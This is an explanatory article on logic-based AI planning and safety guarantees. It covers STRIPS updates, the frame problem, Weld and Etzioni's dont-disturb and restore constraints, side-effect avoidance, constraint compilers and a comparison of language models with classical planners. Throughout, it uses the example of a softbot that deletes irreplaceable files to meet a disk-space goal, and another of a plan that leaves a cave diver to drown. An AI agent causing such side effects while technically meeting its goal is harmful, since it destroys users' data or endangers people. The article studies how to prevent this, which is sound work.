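# Logic-based planning and safety guarantees for AI agents

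## Fluents, actions and the form of a planner's guarantee

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions ahead of time. A planner takes a description of the current state, the effects of each available action, and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. In logic-based planning, these descriptions are written in a formal language, so a program can prove, before the agent acts, that the sequence reaches the goal and never passes through a state the agent's users have ruled out. Language models and neural policies choose actions from trained parameters and don't provide such proofs by themselves, which is why a technique from around 1970 still matters to people who want guarantees about AI agents. The proofs are sound, but they depend on premises about the world, and most of the difficulty is in getting those premises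 right.

### A disk, a tape and two files

The basic unit of description is the *fluent*, a fact about the world that can change over time. John McCarthy, who brought the word into AI, borrowed it from Isaac Newton, according to Soutchanski's *Introduction to Situation Calculus* (2025). For example, "the door is open" is a fluent, but "seven is a prime number" is not, because no action could change it. A *state* makes every fluent either true or false, and is usually written as a list of the true fluents, with the rest treated as false.

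An *action* has *preconditions*, which must be true for the action to be applicable, and *effects*, the fluents it makes true or false. The preconditions and effects of all the actions form the *action model*. A *goal* is a condition on states. A *plan* is a sequence of actions, and it is *sound* if every action is applicable in the state where it is taken and the last state satisfies the goal.

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives an example of why soundness is not enough. A user tells a softbot (a software robot) to bring disk use below 90 per cent. It succeeds, but the user then finds that it deleted irreplaceable LaTeX files without first copying them to tape. The softbot did not malfunction, since the order mentioned only disk space and deleting files frees disk space.

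A simplified version of this agent has two actions and needs three kinds of fluent: `exists(f)`, meaning file f is on the disk; `backed_up(f)`, meaning the tape holds a copy of f; and `tape_online`.

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| `backup(f)` | `exists(f)`, `tape_online` | `backed_up(f)` | nothing |
| `delete(f)` | `exists(f)` | nothing | `exists(f)` |

Suppose the disk holds two files, `paper` and `notes`, and removing either one frees enough space. The goal is then that at least one of them no longer exists. The plan must also satisfy a *safety constraint*, a condition that must hold in every state along the way. Here, the constraint is that every file on the disk at the start either still exists or has a backup.

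Two files give five fluents, so there are 2⁵ = 32 conceivable states. With n files there are 2²ⁿ⁺¹, or about two trillion for twenty files. This growth is one reason finding plans is hard. Proving something about a single plan is much easier because only the states along that plan matter.

### Computing the next state

To work out those states a planner needs a rule for what an action does to a state. The standard rule goes back to STRIPS, a problem solver that the Stanford Research Institute built for its robot. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, gave each action a name, a precondition formula and two lists: an *add list* of what becomes true and a *delete list* of what stops being true, or at least stops being certain. STRIPS kept its states as sets of logical formulas and called on a theorem prover to decide whether a precondition followed from them. With plain sets of facts, as in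 the disk example, the rule fits on one line. If Pre(a) ⊆ s, so that every precondition of action a is in the present state s, then the next state is

s′ = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

In words: take the present state, strike out what the action makes false, put in what it makes true, and leave the rest alone.

Now take the plan "`backup(paper)`, then `delete(paper)`", starting with both files on the disk, the tape drive online and no backups.

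| Moment | Fluents that are true | Constraint | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | `exists(paper)`, `exists(notes)`, `tape_online` | holds, since both files exist | not reached |
| After `backup(paper)` | `exists(paper)`, `exists(notes)`, `tape_online`, `backed_up(paper)` | holds, since both files exist | not reached |
| After `delete(paper)` | `exists(notes)`, `tape_online`, `backed_up(paper)` | holds, since `paper` has a backup and `notes` exists | reached |

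Both actions are applicable when their turn comes, because `backup(paper)` requires the file and the tape drive, and `delete(paper)` requires only the file. So the plan is sound and satisfies the constraint in all three states.

The one-step plan `delete(paper)` is also sound. A planner that is given only the goal and favors shorter plans would prefer it, but the plan breaks the constraint as soon as it runs. Swapping the two steps is worse, because after the deletion there is nothing left to copy, so the precondition of `backup(paper)` fails.

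### What stays the same

The simplest part of the update rule is that fluents an action doesn't affect stay the same, but it took researchers a surprising amount of work to formulate.

McCarthy's *situation calculus* (1963) describes change in ordinary first-order logic. Every fluent takes a situation as an extra argument, and do(a, s) stands for the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. Planning then becomes theorem proving. In a system by Cordell Green that Nilsson and Fikes discuss, the request to get box B to place b becomes the theorem that B is at b in some situation, and a constructive proof of the theorem contains the plan. However, an axiom about an effect covers only that effect. The axiom "if the robot goes to y, the robot is at y" implies nothing about the box in the corner. Proving that the box is still there requires another axiom, as does every other pair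 of an action and a fluent that the action leaves unchanged.

McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the *frame problem* in 1969. Soutchanski estimates that a domain with A actions and F fluents needs about 2 · A · F extra axioms in the worst case. A modest domain of 100 actions and 1,000 fluents would then need about 200,000 axioms to state what the actions leave unchanged.

STRIPS gets around the problem by convention. The description of an action names only the relations that the action affects, and the program carries all the others over unchanged. Raymond Reiter found a way in 1991 to get the same economy inside the logic, with one *successor state axiom* per fluent. For a fluent F it has the form

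F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

Here γ⁺ collects all the conditions under which an action makes F true, and γ⁻ all those under which an action makes it false. F holds after the action exactly if the action made it true, or it held before and the action did not make it false. This is the STRIPS rule again, taken one fluent at a time. The disk example needs three such axioms:

- exists(f, do(a, s)) ↔ exists(f, s) ∧ a ≠ delete(f)
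- backed_up(f, do(a, s)) ↔ a = backup(f) ∨ backed_up(f, s)
- tape_online(do(a, s)) ↔ tape_online(s)

Adding one precondition axiom per action brings the total to F + A, or 1,100 in the larger domain. This count leaves out some routine axioms stating that actions with different names are different.

The saving depends on what Soutchanski calls the causal completeness assumption, which is that the listed ways of changing a fluent are the only ones. Reiter claimed to solve the frame problem only "sometimes", which Soutchanski explains as cases where actions are simple, sequential, deterministic and without duration, and where no constraints link fluents to one another.

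This assumption matters for safety because omitting an effect from the model amounts to claiming that nothing changes. The third axiom above implies that the tape drive never goes offline, though nobody meant to claim that. Similarly, the real backup program might rewind the tape and overwrite the previous copy. If the modeler forgot to put that on the delete list, the planner will still treat the earlier file as backed up, and the proof will still go through.

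### Missing preconditions and indirect effects

Preconditions have a similar weakness. In *Circumscription*, McCarthy considers what it takes to cross a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. However long the list grows, someone can always think of another requirement. This is the *qualification problem*. In *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), McCarthy gives the example of a passing hawk dropping a cow turd into the exhaust stack of a diesel boat. The disk agent's `backup(f)` likewise needs not only the file and the drive but also free space on the tape, permission to read the file, a cartridge without a write-protect tab, and an endless list of other conditions.

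*Reasoning About Action II* identifies three difficulties with qualifications. Listing them all may be infeasible, checking them all before every action may take too much computation, and the model's language may be unable to express some of them. The paper offers a way to state qualifications compactly and check them efficiently, but it sets aside those the language cannot express. These are arguably the most worrying for a safety argument, because a planner with no fluent for write-protect tabs cannot account for them in its proof, however carefully it plans.

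Reiter's approach, in Soutchanski's account, is to ignore "minor" qualifications and treat the written preconditions as complete, so "the action is possible only if these conditions hold" becomes "if and only if". McCarthy's circumscription makes the same assumption more openly, by concluding that nothing prevents an action unless the known facts imply that something does. Learning a new fact, such as a leak in the boat, can overturn that conclusion, whereas a deduction still follows from its premises when new facts are added. The assumption is harmless in a puzzle, which is understood to state every relevant fact. In life, McCarthy writes, circumscription is "a rule of conjecture". A planner's proof is therefore deductive given its model, but the claim that the plan will actually work depends on a guess, often a very good one, that the written preconditions are complete.

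The *ramification problem* concerns the indirect effects of actions. In Ginsberg and Smith's example, two floor ducts ventilate a room, and a plant already blocks one of them. If someone pushes a bookcase over the other, the room becomes stuffy, and the television on the bottom shelf moves too. Nobody would want to list all these effects under "move the bookcase", and many of them depend on where other objects are.

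The tape can go wrong in the same way. Suppose one file on the disk is the tape's index, without which nobody can restore anything from the tape. Deleting it makes `exists(index)` false, which the model includes, but also makes every backup unusable, which the model leaves out. An agent that has already archived and deleted `paper` could then archive and delete the index. It would have a proof that every original file either exists or has a backup, but nobody could restore `paper`.

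Ginsberg and Smith show that general laws, such as "no two objects occupy the same place", are not enough for a program to derive an action's indirect effects. If a block already stands where a robot arm is about to put another, the law does not settle whether the move fails or the first block gets knocked aside. Similarly, a potato in a car's tailpipe may stop the engine from starting, but one in the space shuttle's exhaust nozzle would not. Somebody still has to decide, for each action, which laws block it and which produce further effects. Weld and Etzioni avoid this decision by banning general laws from their models, so each action description must list every change. They call this "unpalatable" but standard.

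The standard notation for planning problems developed similarly. The committee for a 1998 planning competition created PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, and Weld co-wrote the manual, *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998). The original language included both domain axioms, which are general laws of this kind, and safety constraints. The competition had used neither, and the subset for the next one, in 2000, dropped both, according to the list of defining documents in *PDDL papers* from ICAPS, the field's main conference. In the notation used for competition, then, a problem consisted of an action model, an initial state and a goal, with no separate way to specify harm.

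### The guarantee and its conditions

With these pieces the guarantee can take an exact form. Let s₀ be the initial state, a₁, …, aₙ the plan, and C the safety constraint. The planner computes s₁, …, sₙ with the update rule, checks that each action is applicable in the state before it, and checks that C holds in every state from s₀ to sₙ. Then:

> If the action model, the initial state and the constraint are right, and execution follows the plan, the constraint is never violated.

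The proof is by induction on the steps of the plan. The world starts in s₀ because the model's initial state is correct. Suppose the world is in sᵢ₋₁ just before aᵢ is executed. Then aᵢ is applicable because the model's preconditions are correct, and it leads to sᵢ because the model's effects are correct and nothing else interferes. So the world passes through exactly the states that the planner computed, all of which it has checked.

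For Weld and Etzioni, "right" here requires that the agent have complete and correct information about the initial state, that the agent be the only cause of change, and that each action be indivisible and have entirely predictable effects. Brachman and Levesque (2005) count the absence of hidden outside actions among the limitations of the situation calculus. This assumption is easy to break, for example when a colleague switches off the tape drive between planning and execution.

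The guarantee also depends on execution. Nilsson and Fikes ask their readers to distinguish an operator, which the planner applies to a description of the world, from the routine that makes the robot move. Proofs are about operators, so what the planner has shown about `delete(f)` holds for a real disk only if the command that runs has the described effect on the file that `f` refers to.

The constraint needs to be right in a different sense, because facts about disks and tapes don't determine which outcomes count as harm. The constraint "every original file exists or has a backup" permits an agent to copy a confidential letter to a tape that the whole department can read. The planner's proof for that plan is valid because the constraint prohibits losing files but not disclosing their contents.

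The guarantee still has content, because it turns an open-ended worry about what an agent might do into specific claims. Some are easy to check, such as whether the drive is online, and others are much harder, such as whether anything else ever writes to this tape. If one of the claims is false, how much of the guarantee still holds depends on which claim it is and on the direction of the error. Weld and Etzioni openly acknowledged these limits. They subtitled their paper "a call to arms" and wrote at its end that the most important question was how to weaken the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

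### Two meanings of "safe"

The literature uses "safe" for two properties, and one can easily hold without the other. Weld and Etzioni call an agent safe when it guarantees to respect constraints against stated harms, such as never deleting a file that has no copy on tape. In research on learning action models from data, the word concerns whether plans fail, regardless of harm. A *safe action model* allows an action only where the real preconditions hold, and then predicts the real result exactly, so a plan that is sound in the model will not fail when an agent executes it.

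The one-step plan `delete(paper)` is completely safe in the second sense. The file exists, so the command works and frees disk space, but the paper is lost. Now suppose the agent follows the careful plan, "backup, then delete", when the model lists the drive as online but it is actually offline. This plan fails at its first step. If the agent stops there, the disk stays full but no harm follows. If the agent ignores the error and continues, `delete(paper)` still succeeds, because its only precondition is that the file exists, and it destroys the only copy.

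## Enforcing safety constraints while planning

A planner that considers only the goal will choose `delete(paper)`, so it must enforce the safety constraint during the search. Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of constraint that take little computation to enforce this way.

### Don't disturb, and clean up afterwards

A *dont-disturb* constraint names a condition that the agent must never make false. Let W₀ describe the initial state, Wⱼ the state after the j-th of n actions, and C a logical condition that may contain variables. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every step j and every way θ of putting objects in place of the variables,

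if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

where ⊨ means "implies". The disk constraint becomes dont-disturb(`exists(f)` ∨ `backed_up(f)`), and θ replaces f by `paper` or `notes`.

The "if" limits the constraint to what already held at the start. Suppose the condition is that all of a user's files are read-protected, and one of them is already readable when the agent starts. The agent may leave that file as it is, but it must not make another one readable. Under the same clause, the agent may create a temporary file on the disk and then delete it, since at the start that file neither existed nor had a backup.

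Dont-disturb constraints can never contradict one another, because an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them, whoever wrote them. Constraints that require a condition to hold can conflict. One administrator may require every file to be encrypted and another may require that none is, and in first-order logic no algorithm can decide in general whether such a set is consistent. Weld and Etzioni even allow dont-disturb(P ∧ ¬P), which they interpret as an order not to change P at all. Taken literally, their definition makes this constraint impose nothing, because the formula is never true at the start. Two separate constraints, one for P and one for ¬P, do have the intended effect. Although dont-disturb constraints are always consistent, they may leave the agent nothing useful to do.

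A *restore* constraint is weaker. It applies only to the final state, and it gives way to the goal G:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

With restore(`compressed(f)`), an agent may uncompress old mail files to search them, provided it compresses them again before it finishes. The agent gives dont-disturb strict priority over the goal, and the goal strict priority over restore. It must therefore refuse an order to free disk space if the only way to do so is to delete files that have no copy, but it goes ahead with an order even if the only way to carry it out leaves a file uncompressed.

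### Testing each action for threats

Weld and Etzioni had in mind a planner that builds a plan by adding actions, each of which achieves some open subgoal. Before it adds an action, the planner compares every effect E of that action with every constraint C and computes violation(E, C), the condition under which the effect would break the constraint. If the effect is ¬P and the constraint is P ∨ Q, the result is ¬Q. For the deletion,

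violation(¬`exists(paper)`, `exists(f)` ∨ `backed_up(f)`) = ¬`backed_up(paper)`

A call takes O(ec) time, where e is the number of literals (fluents or negated fluents) in the action's effects and c is the number of literals in the constraint, written as an "and" of "or"s. `delete(paper)` has one effect and the constraint has two literals, so the call needs very little computation.

If the result is anything other than "false", the planner has four possible responses.

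| Response | When it works | Example on the disk |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start, so the action does no new damage | Deleting a temporary file that the agent itself made |
| Confront | The effect occurs only under a condition S, so the planner adds ¬S as a subgoal | `backup(notes)` overwrites the copy of `paper` only if the tape is at its beginning, so the planner winds the tape forward first |
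| Evade | The planner can make the violation condition false by the time the action is done | The planner makes sure that `paper` has a backup |
| Refuse | Always | The planner drops `delete(paper)` and looks for another way to free space |

The planner can handle `delete(paper)` by evasion. Disavowing fails because the file exists at the start, and confronting fails because the deletion has no condition attached. Evasion requires `backed_up(paper)` to be true after the deletion. Deleting a file does not create a backup, so `backed_up(paper)` must be true beforehand. The planner makes this a new subgoal and adds `backup(paper)` to achieve it, which gives the careful plan.

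None of the responses takes long to compute, but their effect on the search as a whole is harder to predict. Refusals remove branches, which may speed the planner up, but the planner may also have to search much deeper for a safe plan, or may never halt. When an action still contains unfilled variables, the test may also be too cautious and report a threat that would never arise. The planner then stays safe but can miss a plan that exists.

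For restore constraints, the planner first reaches the goal and then adds cleanup goals for whatever it disturbed. It also checks the cleanup actions, since they can make a new mess, as when wiping a countertop drops crumbs on a clean floor. This method can fail if two actions would each achieve the goal and the planner chooses the one whose mess is permanent, because the second phase does not revisit that choice. Weld and Etzioni found no such failure in the cases they examined, which they attribute to most actions in software and kitchens being reversible.

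Weld and Etzioni did not claim to have found the right way to represent harm. Some goals legitimately use things up (an omelet takes eggs), and neither dont-disturb nor restore constraints limit how many eggs the agent may use. Requiring the planner to use as few as possible might force it to examine every plan. They had avoided utility functions for the same reason, since assigning a value to each outcome turns planning into a search for the best plan instead of any acceptable one. As a result, dont-disturb permits no trade-offs: an agent may not sacrifice one worthless uncopied file to save a hundred valuable ones. They also considered making the agent prevent harm by others, but conjectured that users would find this "extremely annoying", and worried that an agent with incomplete information might spend all its time checking for danger.

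### Harms that nobody listed

All this assumes that somebody thought to write the constraint down, which the user in the original story did not. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) starts from the goal alone and counts any change that is not part of the goal as a side effect. The simplest policy is then to choose the plan that leaves the fewest fluents changed.

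In the disk example, a planner that minimizes change will wrongly skip the backup. The one-step plan `delete(paper)` changes one fluent, whereas the plan that backs up the paper first changes two, because it also makes `backed_up(paper)` true.

Klassen and colleagues offer a better measure, which is whether the plan stops somebody from achieving a goal they could have achieved before. Suppose the user can copy a file back from tape, and may later want `paper` on the disk again. The user can still achieve this goal after the careful plan, but not after the one-step plan. A plan has a *goal side effect* for each listed future goal that it makes unachievable. A stricter measure, the *policy side effect*, also counts cases where the other agent could still reach its goal but not by the method it was going to use.

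A planner that minimizes the total cost of its actions can handle all of these. To count changed fluents, the compiled problem adds an `end` action, which becomes available once the goal is reached. After `end`, the planner must process every fluent, at a cost of 0 if the fluent kept its value and 1 if it changed. For future goals, the compiled problem saves a copy of the state, lets the planner try to reach one goal with the other agent's actions, then restores the state and repeats this for the next goal. Each goal the planner skips adds to the cost.

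In the main example, a robot truck leaks oil on every cell it crosses, and animals cannot enter oily cells. The direct route to its factory blocks all three of the animals' goals. The goal-preserving plan, in which the truck uses its limited ability to clean up, blocks only one. In five of the twelve test problems, ordinary planning blocked at least one future goal, while goal-preserving planning did so only in the truck problem. In another problem, minimizing changed fluents reduced their number from six to two but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open, so the problem in the tape example also occurs elsewhere. Goal-preserving planning took 38 seconds for the truck, compared with half a second for planning that ignored side effects.

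Someone still has to supply the list of future goals, and a plan that protects the listed goals may make others impossible to achieve. The method also accounts only for what the next agent can do after the plan ends, not for what happens to people working alongside the agent carrying it out. And it cannot protect a vase if no fluent represents whether the vase is broken. Hand-written models usually have few such fluents. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, expect that models learned from data may have many more. Users would then be more likely to leave something out of their goals, but a planner could also detect side effects they never thought of.

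### What a state constraint does to an action

Like Ginsberg and Smith's general laws, a constraint on states, such as "every file exists or has a backup", can be read either as implying further effects of an action or as forbidding actions that would make it false. *State Constraints Revisited* (Lin and Reiter, 1994) gave the standard treatment of such constraints in the situation calculus.

McIlraith (1997), in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*, uses the water supply of a power plant to illustrate laws that imply effects and laws that forbid actions. "If the pump and its power supply work and the pump is on, water enters the header" implies that switching on the pump makes water flow. "The pump is not on during manual filling" forbids switching on the pump while somebody is filling the header by hand. Even when a law is known to imply effects, logic alone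 does not determine which effect follows. When the pump is switched on, the first law remains true if water flows, but also if the pump or its power supply breaks at that moment.

According to *Representing Actions and State Constraints in Model-Based Diagnosis* (McIlraith, 1997), there is no provably correct automatic method for telling the two kinds apart, only rules of thumb. A law of the form "if A then B" usually implies effects, and one of the form "not both A and B" usually forbids actions. These rules depend on how someone wrote the law. For example, the disk constraint is logically equivalent to "if a file does not exist, it has a backup". A program that applied the first rule to that sentence would conclude that deleting a file creates a backup of it. It would then use this false conclusion to prove that deleting `paper` is safe, and delete it.

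So the disk constraint has to forbid actions, and Lin and Reiter's method, as McIlraith describes it, works out which ones by *regression*. Regression takes a condition that should hold after an action and computes what must hold before it. The rule is to replace every fluent F in the condition by

γ⁺ ∨ (F ∧ ¬γ⁻)

which is the right-hand side of Reiter's successor state axiom (γ⁺ makes F true, γ⁻ makes it false). Now take the constraint for an arbitrary file g and regress it through `delete(f)`:

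- `exists(g)` becomes `exists(g)` ∧ g ≠ f, because the deletion removes f and nothing else.
- `backed_up(g)` stays as it is, because deleting does not affect backups.
- The whole constraint becomes (`exists(g)` ∧ g ≠ f) ∨ `backed_up(g)`.

For any file other than f, this condition is the same as the constraint, which already holds. For f, the first half is false, which leaves `backed_up(f)`. `delete(f)` therefore gets a second precondition, so the file must have a backup as well as exist. The same calculation for `backup(f)` adds no precondition, since making a copy cannot break the constraint. The one-step plan is no longer applicable, and any planner can use the new action model without handling the constraint separately.

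*Combined Task and Motion Planning as Classical AI Planning* (Ferrer-Mestres, Francès and Geffner, 2016) uses state constraints in this way to keep a robot's arm from hitting objects on a table. The paper warns against confusing these constraints with *invariants*, which are already true in every reachable state. In its blocks example, one invariant is that no block rests on two others at once, so adding it as a constraint would rule out no reachable states.

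A prohibition written as a precondition restricts only the planner. A backup needs the tape drive online because of how the hardware works, but `delete(f)` needs a backup only because someone chose to require one, and the real delete command works without a backup. Blocking the command when something other than the planner issues it takes a separate check at run time.

### Constraints on the order of events

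Some requirements concern the whole course of a plan. PDDL3, the version of the planning language for the fifth international planning competition, introduced operators for them. Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues (2025), in *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning*, define them over the sequence of states s₀, …, sₙ that a plan passes through. The main ones are:

| Operator | Exact meaning | Example |
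|---|---|---|
| always(φ) | φ holds in every state | Every file exists or has a backup |
| sometime-before(φ, ψ) | If φ holds in sᵢ, then ψ holds in some sⱼ with j < i | Before `paper` is gone, there has been a backup of it |
| at-most-once(φ) | φ holds during at most one unbroken stretch of states | The agent brings the tape online only once |

The first two examples look alike but rule out different plans. If the agent backs up `paper`, overwrites the copy and then deletes the file, it satisfies "sometime-before" because a backup existed at some earlier point. The file is still lost, and only "always" rules this out. Conversely, a single action that moved a file to tape would satisfy "always" but violate "sometime-before", which requires the backup to exist in a strictly earlier state.

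A program can enforce sometime-before(φ, ψ) by turning it into a finite automaton. Here φ is "`paper` does not exist" and ψ is "`paper` has a backup", so the automaton reads the states one by one and records whether `paper` has had a backup yet.

| Automaton is in | φ false, ψ false | φ false, ψ true | φ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| *waiting* | stays in *waiting* | moves to *seen* | moves to *violated* |
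| *seen* | stays in *seen* | stays in *seen* | stays in *seen* |
| *violated* | stays in *violated* | stays in *violated* | stays in *violated* |

The automaton begins in *waiting* and accepts any plan that does not end in *violated*. For the careful plan, it stays in *waiting* after reading the initial state, moves to *seen* after the backup, and stays there after the deletion. For the one-step plan, it goes directly from *waiting* to *violated*.

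A compiler then encodes the automaton in the planning problem by adding a fluent, `seen`, that records the automaton's state. The automaton reads the state after an action, but the planner must choose the action beforehand, so the compiler again uses regression to determine in advance whether φ or ψ will hold afterward. It adds `seen` to the effects of `backup(paper)`, which always makes ψ true, and to the preconditions of `delete(paper)`, which always makes φ true. The result is an ordinary planning problem without constraints. For "always", the same procedure gives exactly the precondition on `delete(f)` worked out earlier.

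### How well compilation works

The older compiler TCORE needs a separate copy of each action for every combination of objects. Two files require few copies, but an action with several parameters and hundreds of objects requires hundreds of thousands. To avoid this, Mantenoglou and colleagues wrote two *lifted* compilers, which work on the general action `delete(f)` without replacing its variable with specific objects. LiftedTCORE uses regression, with equations such as "f = `paper`" to pick out the relevant cases. LCC doesn't use regression. It allows an action that breaks a constraint but then blocks every later action, including a special final action that every complete plan needs. Both compilers provably produce a problem with the same solutions as the original, apart from that final action.

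The tests covered 280 problems from the seven domains of the latest planning competition, with a limit of half an hour and 8 gigabytes for each. LCC and LiftedTCORE produced problems with 7 or 8 actions on average, compared with about 21,000 for TCORE, and took less than a tenth of a second to compile them instead of about five seconds. Yet the LAMA planner solved about as many problems with TCORE (245) as with LCC (246) or LiftedTCORE (238). LAMA replaces the variables in actions with specific objects before it searches, so much of the benefit of having fewer actions disappears. With hundreds of constraints, TCORE did best, since each constraint affects only a few of its many specific actions.

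A robot planning to move a block needs grasps, positions and trajectories, and there are too many to list in advance. Stream-based planners generate them during the search, so a compiler that needs the full list of objects at the outset cannot be used. *When Automata Meet Streams* (Zaman and Neary, 2026) presents the first compiler that works in this setting. It accepts any constraint in linear temporal logic over finite sequences, which can combine "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" into formulas of any complexity. The compiler turns each constraint into an automaton, and each ordinary action updates the automata using regressed conditions. All the automata share one fluent, `Valid`, which is true at the start and must be true at the goal. An action that breaks a constraint deletes `Valid`, and no action can make it true again.

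An action that breaks a constraint thus remains applicable, but no plan that includes it can reach the goal. Once `Valid` is gone, the planner's usual estimate of the distance to the goal becomes infinite, so it abandons the branch before computing grasps and trajectories. Zaman and Neary also tested a direct version, in which a precondition forbids the action. Because of the way the underlying planner rewrites complicated preconditions, the number of action copies can then grow exponentially with the number of constraints. In one environment, the direct version used up its 3 gigabytes of memory at 15 constraints, before planning had begun. With `Valid`, compilation time grew by only 30 to 80 milliseconds per constraint.

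On 30 standard problems without streams, Zaman and Neary's compiler and TCORE solved all 30, while the two lifted compilers solved 22 each. In the storage problems, the lifted compilers handled only one constraint, while Zaman and Neary's handled 128. This fits the weakness that Mantenoglou and colleagues had reported in their own work. Zaman and Neary's guarantee is a little less firm, however, because they explain why the construction should be correct but don't prove it as a theorem. They did replay every plan to confirm that it met its constraints. The constraints cover only discrete facts such as "the red block has moved", not the geometry of a trajectory. Turning a formula into an automaton can take time doubly exponential in the formula's length, though this rarely matters for short safety rules.

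A planner can also enforce the simple constraint "never φ" without compilation. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) changes the search so that the planner learns which states inevitably lead to φ and avoids them early. In a large experiment, this often worked better than compilation.

### Searching for an unsafe plan

A planner can also check whether an action model allows harm by searching for a plan that reaches the goal but violates the safety constraint on the way. It would return `delete(paper)` for the original disk model, but would find no such plan once the precondition is added to `delete(f)`.

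Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, insist that the search for unsafe plans include the goal. Their example is a cave diver who uses one tank of oxygen for each swim and each photograph and must never be underwater, away from the entrance, without a full tank in reach. Without a goal, both a planner and the model checker Spin (a program that explores the states of a system) found a plan in which the diver drowns: take one tank, enter the water and swim inward. A planner given the goal of photographing the cave and returning the diver to the surface would never produce this plan. When Shrinah and Eder included that goal and stopped the search on reaching it, neither tool found a counterexample, even after an exhaustive search.

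This restriction is reasonable, since engineers who try to fix impossible failures may damage a model that was fine. The results also show that safety depends heavily on the goal. When Shrinah and Eder left out "back on the surface" and asked only for the photograph, both tools found a plan that takes the picture and leaves the diver to drown. They dismiss this plan because a legal goal always includes the return. But a user could forget part of the goal and get a plan that satisfies only the rest, as with Weld and Etzioni's softbot. Only the goal prevents drowning in the diving model, because the actions don't, so checking the model with one goal doesn't show that it is safe with another. The check also applies only to planners that never add unnecessary steps, because a detour could break the constraint even when every direct plan is safe.

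### When there is no safe plan

Finding a plan is much harder than checking one. Deciding whether a planning problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete, even when every action already has its objects filled in. This means it is as hard as any problem that can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and the known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. The plan may also be exponentially long. If 40 fluents represent the digits of a binary counter and each action adds one, counting from all zeros to all ones takes 2⁴⁰ − 1 steps, or about a trillion. PDDL3-style constraints do not move planning into a harder complexity class, because the compiled problem is only moderately larger than the original, but they can make an individual problem much easier or much harder.

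In practice, planners therefore run with a time limit. If a planner runs out of time or memory, a plan may still exist. Mantenoglou and colleagues report 34 problems that LAMA did not solve with their better compiler, but this alone is no reason to think that those problems have no solution. If a *complete* planner, one that is certain to find a plan if there is one, exhausts every possibility without finding a plan, this proves that no sequence of the modeled actions from the given initial state reaches the goal without breaking a constraint. Some planners also produce a certificate of this, which another program can check. In a search for counterexamples, a proof that none exists means that every plan for that goal is safe.

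An agent should refuse a task when no plan satisfies the constraint. Suppose that the tape drive is offline at the start. Deleting either file requires a backup, a backup requires the drive, and no action in the model turns the drive on, so the planner runs out of options almost immediately. If it then plans again without the constraint and finds `delete(paper)`, it has established that the constraint blocks the task, and the agent can report this to the user instead of just failing. The user might decide that `paper` doesn't need a backup, or might switch on the drive, an action that was missing from the model.

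## What can be guaranteed about learned planners

When the tape drive is offline, a complete planner can prove that no acceptable plan exists. A language model may also answer that the task is impossible, and it may well be right, but it provides no proof.

A *learned planner* is a language model or neural policy that chooses actions from trained parameters, without a search that proves the result. It lacks two properties that classical planners can have, completeness and *soundness* (every plan the planner returns is valid). A short program can make up for the lack of soundness by checking each plan, but the lack of completeness is much harder to make up for.

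### Language models against classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that language models can now reliably solve at least small planning problems. For several years, researchers had reported that they could not. Corrêa and colleagues posted the study in November 2025 and later extended it to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The evaluation uses eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, including stacking blocks, running an elevator and pushing boxes around a grid (Sokoban). Each domain has 45 newly generated tasks, since published tasks might be in a model's training data. The tasks are also much larger than earlier ones. The block-stacking tasks have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench, a common benchmark. Some plans run to more than 1,000 steps.

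Each language model received the task in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it could not call a planner or run code. A program called VAL then simulated each plan, and a plan counted only if it passed. The classical planners had half an hour and 8 gigabytes of memory per task.

The researchers then repeated the test with every name replaced by a random string, so that `delete(paper)` might become `x7(q2)`. The change doesn't affect a classical planner, which never uses the meaning of a name, but it prevents a language model from using what it has learned about trucks or elevators.

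| Planner | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar each won a track of the 2023 competition. The totals don't show how much results differed between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks about collecting spanners, where the same few actions repeat, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30. On tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

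Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning traces show that it often recognized a domain from its structure alone, identifying Sokoban, for example, when no recognizable words remained. Memory might therefore have raised its score with random names. But it consistently recognized only four of the eight domains, and its total fell by seven tasks in those four and by the same number in the other four, so recognition cannot explain much of the result. The models use far more computation than the classical planners, which typically solve a task within seconds on one processor core. DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory just to run.

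Even the best model failed on 115 tasks. When LAMA fails, it returns no plan, but a language model can return a wrong plan that looks correct.

### The guarantee comes from the check

VAL is a *validator*, a program that accepts or rejects a plan by simulating it on a formal model. It applies the update rule one action at a time, testing the preconditions before each step and the goal at the end. It also tests any safety constraints in the problem file.

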